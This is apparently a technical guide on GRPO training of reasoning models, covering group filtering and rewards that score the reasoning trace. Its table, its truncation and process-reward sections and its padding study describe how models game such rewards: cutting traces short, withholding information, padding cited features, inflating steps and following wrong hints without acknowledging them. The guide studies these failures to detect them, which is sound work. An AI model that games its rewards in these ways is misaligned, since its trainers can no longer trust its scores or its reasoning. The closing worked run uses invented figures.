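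A group with equal rewards contributes no gradient if the KL and entropy coefficients are also zero. Dropping it can still change the size of the update if the code averages over the remaining groups. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with no KL penalty. Dropping equal-reward groups raised accuracy from 65.0% to 67.1% on MATH-500 and from 65.3% to 66.2% on GSM8K, with a spread across three seeds of about 1.5 points. The model had scored 86.3% on GSM8K before any training, so both runs lowered its accuracy there by more than 20 points, compared with the filter's gain of 0.9 points.

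Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most careful single-answer evidence in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They trained six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters without a KL penalty. Before generating any responses, their filter predicted the model's success rate on each question and chose mostly questions with rates closest to 50%, where reward variance is highest. At an equal number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the other four models showed no significant gain. The share of groups with mixed rewards rose by 8 to 19 points in every setting at the standard learning rate, but the size of the rise didn't predict where accuracy improved.

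Filtering tended to help when the model was likely to fail more than half of the available questions, so that choosing those with about a 50% chance of success made the training set easier. The gain disappeared on both models when Singh and colleagues targeted questions with a 25% chance of success instead. Doubling the learning rate without a filter matched the gain on Qwen3-0.6B. DAPO, which generates replacements for groups whose responses all received the same reward, lost 1.8 points because the discarded responses used up part of the token budget.

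For single-answer training, I would tune the learning rate first and treat filtering by reward variance as a way to save computation. The detector transfers better than the filtering because it needs only questions and traces. If retrieval accuracy on questions with altered numbers falls below that of the starting checkpoint, the next step is to make the model answer without a trace to see whether it still needs its reasoning.

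## Rewarding the reasoning itself

When a model's answers no longer depend on its reasoning, a trainer can give up outcome-only reward and score the trace as well. A penalty for trivial traces already does this in a small way. Researchers have also rewarded properties that good reasoning usually has, but a model can earn every one of these rewards without reasoning better:

| What earns the reward | Extra cost | How to earn it without better reasoning |
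|---|---|---|
| Cutting the trace changes the answer | Five to ten forced answers per response | Withhold useful text, or stop checking |
| Inserting an error changes the answer | Writing the errors and generating five continuations | Never correct a mistake |
| Scrambling the steps makes the answer less likely | Three scoring passes through a frozen model | List wrong candidates before the right one |
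| Another model can find the answer from the trace alone | Two calls to that model | Repeat the question, or argue clearly for any answer |
| The sentences form a well-built argument | A small classifier run on every sentence | Argue well about something irrelevant |
| A learned scorer approves of each step | Running a second large model | Write one step, or almost nothing |
| The trace cites the right evidence | Expert reasons or an exact program | Cite everything |

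### Why truncation rewards shorten the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the truncation test into a reward. Their score, CIR, is

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability of giving its final answer after only the first *k* of the trace's *T* tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With Qwen2.5-3B and an outcome reward, CIR fell on 19 of 40 kinds of puzzle. When they added CIR to the reward, it rose, accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone, and the traces contained more steps specific to the task. Rewarding traces from which another model could find the answer had similar effects. The gain in that score survived a stricter check that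 removed restatements of the question.

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much worse results for truncation rewards. They trained Gemma-3-4B with GRPO on social-relation and number-grid puzzles, then tested it on five unseen kinds of puzzle. Their alternative, also called CRoS, scrambles the reasoning steps instead of removing any.

| Bonus added to the outcome reward | Accuracy, 500 questions | Accuracy, 2,500 questions | Mean tokens | Informative steps |
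|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 43.6% | 1,890 | 52% |
| Answer changes after a cut | 34.2% | 34.3% | 350 | 41% |
| CIR | 34.2% | 35.4% | 316 | 31% |
| CRoS | 46.8% | 44.9% | 1,762 | 54% |

Traces shrink under the simplest truncation bonus because it is higher when the model stops as soon as it reaches an answer. The trainer cuts the trace at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length and forces the model to answer at each cut. The bonus is the share of these answers that differ from the final one. Suppose the model reaches its answer after 500 tokens of a 1,500-token trace and uses the rest to check it. Only the cuts at 0 and 300 tokens come before the answer, so the bonus is 0.4. If the model skips the check, all five cuts come before the answer and the bonus is 1.

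The model can also leave out all useful information, so that every forced answer is a guess that will probably differ from the final one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified only 27% of traces from the model trained with the simple bonus as explicitly deriving the final answer, compared with 30% for CIR and 74% for CRoS.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On the kinds of puzzle used in training, CIR lowered Gemma's accuracy by only two points (32.5% against 34.5%), and Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also measured accuracy on the trained tasks. The large drop was on unseen puzzles, and it depended on the training data. When Yu, Chen and colleagues trained on number grids alone, CIR reached 43.4% on the unseen puzzles, against 39.2% for the outcome reward.

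Rewarding sensitivity to inserted errors creates a different problem, because a model that corrects an error loses the bonus. Self-correction appeared in 12% of traces, down from 18% under the outcome reward, and traces averaged 754 tokens.

A model can also depend on having a trace without depending on its content. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak at a given point in a conversation. A correct decision earned a 30% bonus if truncating the trace changed it. Without a trace, the starting model chose to speak almost every time. If truncation has the same effect, any trace that leads the model to stay silent correctly earns the bonus, whatever the trace contains. The bonus had no measurable effect on decision quality, because results varied more between seeds than between rewards.

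Example traces may be a better remedy than a bonus. On eight tasks where the trace had hardly mattered, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained the model to imitate o3-mini's traces, without the final answers, before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, CIR after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without any. Final accuracy also rose, from about 30% to over 50% with the larger example sets. But the examples come from a stronger model, so the model can learn methods from them that no bonus can supply.

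### What scrambling measures

CRoS treats each line of the trace as a step and makes two random reorderings. A frozen copy of the starting model then scores the final answer after the original trace *s* and after each reordering:

$$F=\ell(s)-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\ell(\tilde{s}_1)+\ell(\tilde{s}_2)\bigr)$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Scrambling keeps all the text, so the model gains nothing by withholding information.

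The reward uses *F* only to rank the correct responses in a group. With four correct responses, the bonuses are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. Wrong responses get no bonus, so the lowest-ranked correct response still scores 0.7 higher than a wrong one. At a weight of 1.0, accuracy averaged over five difficulty levels was 34.5% with raw scores and 39.8% with ranks, compared with 38.0% for the outcome reward. But ranking also turns tiny differences in *F* into fixed bonuses, and when every response in a group is correct, the ranking alone determines the update.

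The accuracy gain is probably real but small. CRoS beat the outcome reward by 1.3 points on the larger test, about the size of the sampling error, and by 1.7 points when averaged over the five difficulty levels, with a total of 12,500 questions. It also did better with a 12-billion-parameter model and with two other training sets, although with one of those sets the lead at the default difficulty was only 0.2 points.

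The evidence for sounder reasoning is weaker. An 8-billion-parameter judge rated both the answer and the reasoning correct in 19.4% of responses after CRoS training and 18.8% after outcome-only training. The answer was correct in 45.8% and 44.2% of responses, respectively. So about 42% of correct answers had sound reasoning in both cases, the same as before any training. With the 12-billion-parameter model, the share was 51% after CRoS training and 46% after outcome-only training.

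One possible reason is that *F* measures how much the frozen copy depends on the order of the steps, not how much the trained model does. A trace that lists several wrong candidates and ends with the right one could score well, because scrambling moves the right one away from the end. Nobody has tested whether models learn to write such traces.

CRoS had side effects too. When a prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, the model followed the hint 22% of the time, compared with 14% after outcome-only training. It acknowledged the hint in 34% of the cases where it followed it, up from 19%. If both figures count the same cases, the share of hints it followed without acknowledging them rose from about 11% to 14.5%. The model also declined unanswerable questions less often.

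### A score for the structure of an argument

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, reward the form of the argument. (Their score is unrelated to the truncation-based detector of the same name.) A small classifier labels the role of each sentence, such as claim, evidence, warrant (a reason linking evidence to a claim), backing for a warrant, or self-monitoring. The score is

$$S=0.7\,V+0.3\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_{\text{good}}-N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{total}}}+1\right)$$

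*V* measures how closely the labels match a list of allowed combinations, and the *N*s count transitions between neighbouring sentences, such as from a warrant to a claim (good) or from one self-check to another (bad). A trace labelled warrant, claim, backing, claim and evaluation gets the full score of 1, regardless of its content.

They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. A correct answer earned 2 points, *S* added at most 1, and a length term rose toward 1 with the number of sentences, so a correct answer always earned more than a wrong one.

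| Training reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Accuracy and length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Accuracy, length and argument structure | 84.69% | 59.90% |

The middle row shows that the accuracy and length rewards alone don't produce the whole gain. The 6.8-point difference on GSM8K is more than four times the sampling error, while the 2-point difference on ARC-Challenge is about equal to it. The two trained models shared a length reward but may still have written traces of different lengths. The paper sometimes describes its baseline as accuracy-only, but no run used the accuracy reward alone.

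These controls also don't show that better arguments caused the gain. The model sampled four responses per question and began at about 75% accuracy, so at least 32% of its groups would have contained only correct answers. In those groups, all of the signal came from the length and structure terms, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled it to full strength. The gain may instead have come from penalizing consecutive self-checks, which could have reduced the loops common in small distilled models. Two further runs could help separate these explanations, one with the sentence labels shuffled and one with only a penalty for consecutive self-checks.

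Kim and Yang chose the good and bad transitions by trying many sets and keeping the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. Those benchmarks included GSM8K and ARC, so the score was partly fitted to the tests.

Their preliminary runs show how much the structure score relies on the accuracy reward. Rewarding structure alone shrank the traces to a single claim with minimal evidence. When the runs rewarded structure and length but not accuracy, the model wrote well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant.

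### Scoring individual steps

Process reward models, which learn to score individual steps, fail in similar ways when they are the only source of reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on AIME 2024 problems. Scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and they attribute about 43% of the gain in score to style.

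How the model fails depends on how the reward combines the scores of the steps. One scorer used the last step's score as the reward, and the model learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. Another used the lowest score of any step, and the model wrote very little, probably because fewer steps leave fewer chances for a low score. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), some models wrote empty responses and others put the whole solution into one long step.

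Averaging step scores creates the opposite incentive, which is to add easy steps. Two doubtful steps that each score 0.5 average 0.5, but adding eight trivial steps that each score 1 raises the average to 0.9. *ScalePRM* (2025) found this kind of step inflation. When the reward had no format rule, models also appended an already solved problem and got full reward despite failing the actual question.

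It is harder for a model to earn reward through style alone when its reasons are compared with reasons written by people. Wang and colleagues, who found that outcome-only training made judge models give vaguer reasons, rewarded matches with an expert's reasons and multiplied that reward by correctness. The share of human reasons the models recovered rose from 25% to 37%. A single broad remark couldn't match several human reasons. However, the reward didn't penalize unmatched reasons added to the end of the list, and the training didn't cap the list's length, so models could still pad their lists.

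### A checker that cannot detect padding

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured padding exactly. Their 4-billion-parameter model explained why a rule had allowed or blocked a request with ten features, such as the user's role. A program can examine all 124,416 possible requests and find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The true reward, apart from small penalties, is

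$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of cited features that matter and *R* is the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites.

A weaker checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. One response from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 0.55, but the checker gave it 1. On 96 held-out cases, the checker's average score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With a second seed, the true reward ended at 0.639.

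| Reward used in training | True reward after training | Steps without a learning signal, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 | 11 and 24 |
| Evidence is sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 | 68 and 51 |
| Decision is correct (outcome-only) | 0.714 | 137 |
| Model judge extracts the cited features | 0.865 | 26 |

The outcome-only run learned almost nothing because nearly every response already contained the right decision. Its true reward changed by less than the sampling error, so in this experiment a weak reward on the reasons did more harm than no reward on them. That ranking may not hold in general, because when the researchers repeated the experiment with different training code, one outcome-only run ended 0.094 below the exact-reward run, about the same shortfall as with the sufficiency checker.

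The direction of the padding result is more reliable than its size. The sufficiency checker did worse than the exact reward in all ten further comparisons, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. The number of cited features rose every time. A plot of explanation length would not have shown this increase in the original runs, because the explanations became shorter as they cited more features.

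A trainer can test for this fault before training. The researchers wrote explanations whose true scores they knew, including faithful, partial and padded ones, and counted how often each checker scored the worse of two explanations higher. The error rate was 45% for the outcome-only reward, 21% for the sufficiency checker and 9% for the model judge, which did no measurable harm in training. To repair the sufficiency checker, a trainer can include precision, so that citing irrelevant features lowers the reward.

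I would run this audit on any proposed trace reward, using padded, reordered and irrelevant traces as well as sound ones. If the reward often scores the wrong trace higher, it's better to leave it out of training and test for the property instead.

### Judging a finished run

The same procedure works whether the reward covered only the answer or the trace as well:

1. Run the starting checkpoint and the final model on the same held-out questions, with the same prompt, temperature and token limit. Repeat the training with a second seed if the budget allows.
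2. Report accuracy alongside the lengths of correct and wrong responses, the truncation rate, the repetition rate and the share of responses with valid format.
3. Repeat the test with each suspected surface cue broken.
4. Report at least one measure of the reasoning that was never part of the reward and doesn't come from the same judge.

The reward in the second step has to account for length and quality together. In *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), a length penalty that did not depend on quality cut the share of outputs with explicit reasoning from 72.0% to 0.2%. Quality rose at first, then fell below its starting level.

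In this invented run, a trainer fine-tunes a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four-option arithmetic questions where the correct option is A half the time. The reward is 1 for the right letter, plus a bonus if another model can find the answer from the trace. Each test has 1,000 questions and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The rows between the first and last come from the test with shuffled options, and the last row uses generated problems.

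| Measure (invented figures) | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, correct option at A half the time | 52% | 67% |
| Accuracy, options shuffled | 51% | 53% |
| Chose A | 25% | 66% |
| Mean tokens, correct responses | 600 | 620 |
| Mean tokens, wrong responses that finished | 900 | 1,700 |
| Truncation rate | 2% | 5% |
| Repetition rate, wrong responses that finished | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Valid format, finished responses | 88% | 99% |
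| Traces that earn the bonus | 55% | 86% |
| Traces that pass a step-checking program, never rewarded | 31% | 30% |

In the first row, the gain appears to be 15 points. With the options shuffled, the gain is 2 points, which is about the size of the sampling error. The model also now chooses A on two thirds of the questions. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the position of the answer.

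Mean length on the shuffled test, counting truncated responses as 4,096 tokens, rises from about 810 to 1,250 tokens. Correct responses account for about 5% of that increase. The rest comes from wrong and truncated responses, and the wrong ones have become much more repetitive. The bonus has taught the model to write traces that another model can follow, but the step-checking program finds no more valid traces than before.

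I would reject this checkpoint and retrain from the start with shuffled options. I would also audit the bonus or drop it, and check whether the loss divides by response length. If accuracy on shuffled options had risen to 60% but the step-check results had not changed, I would keep the model for its answers but not rely on its traces as explanations.
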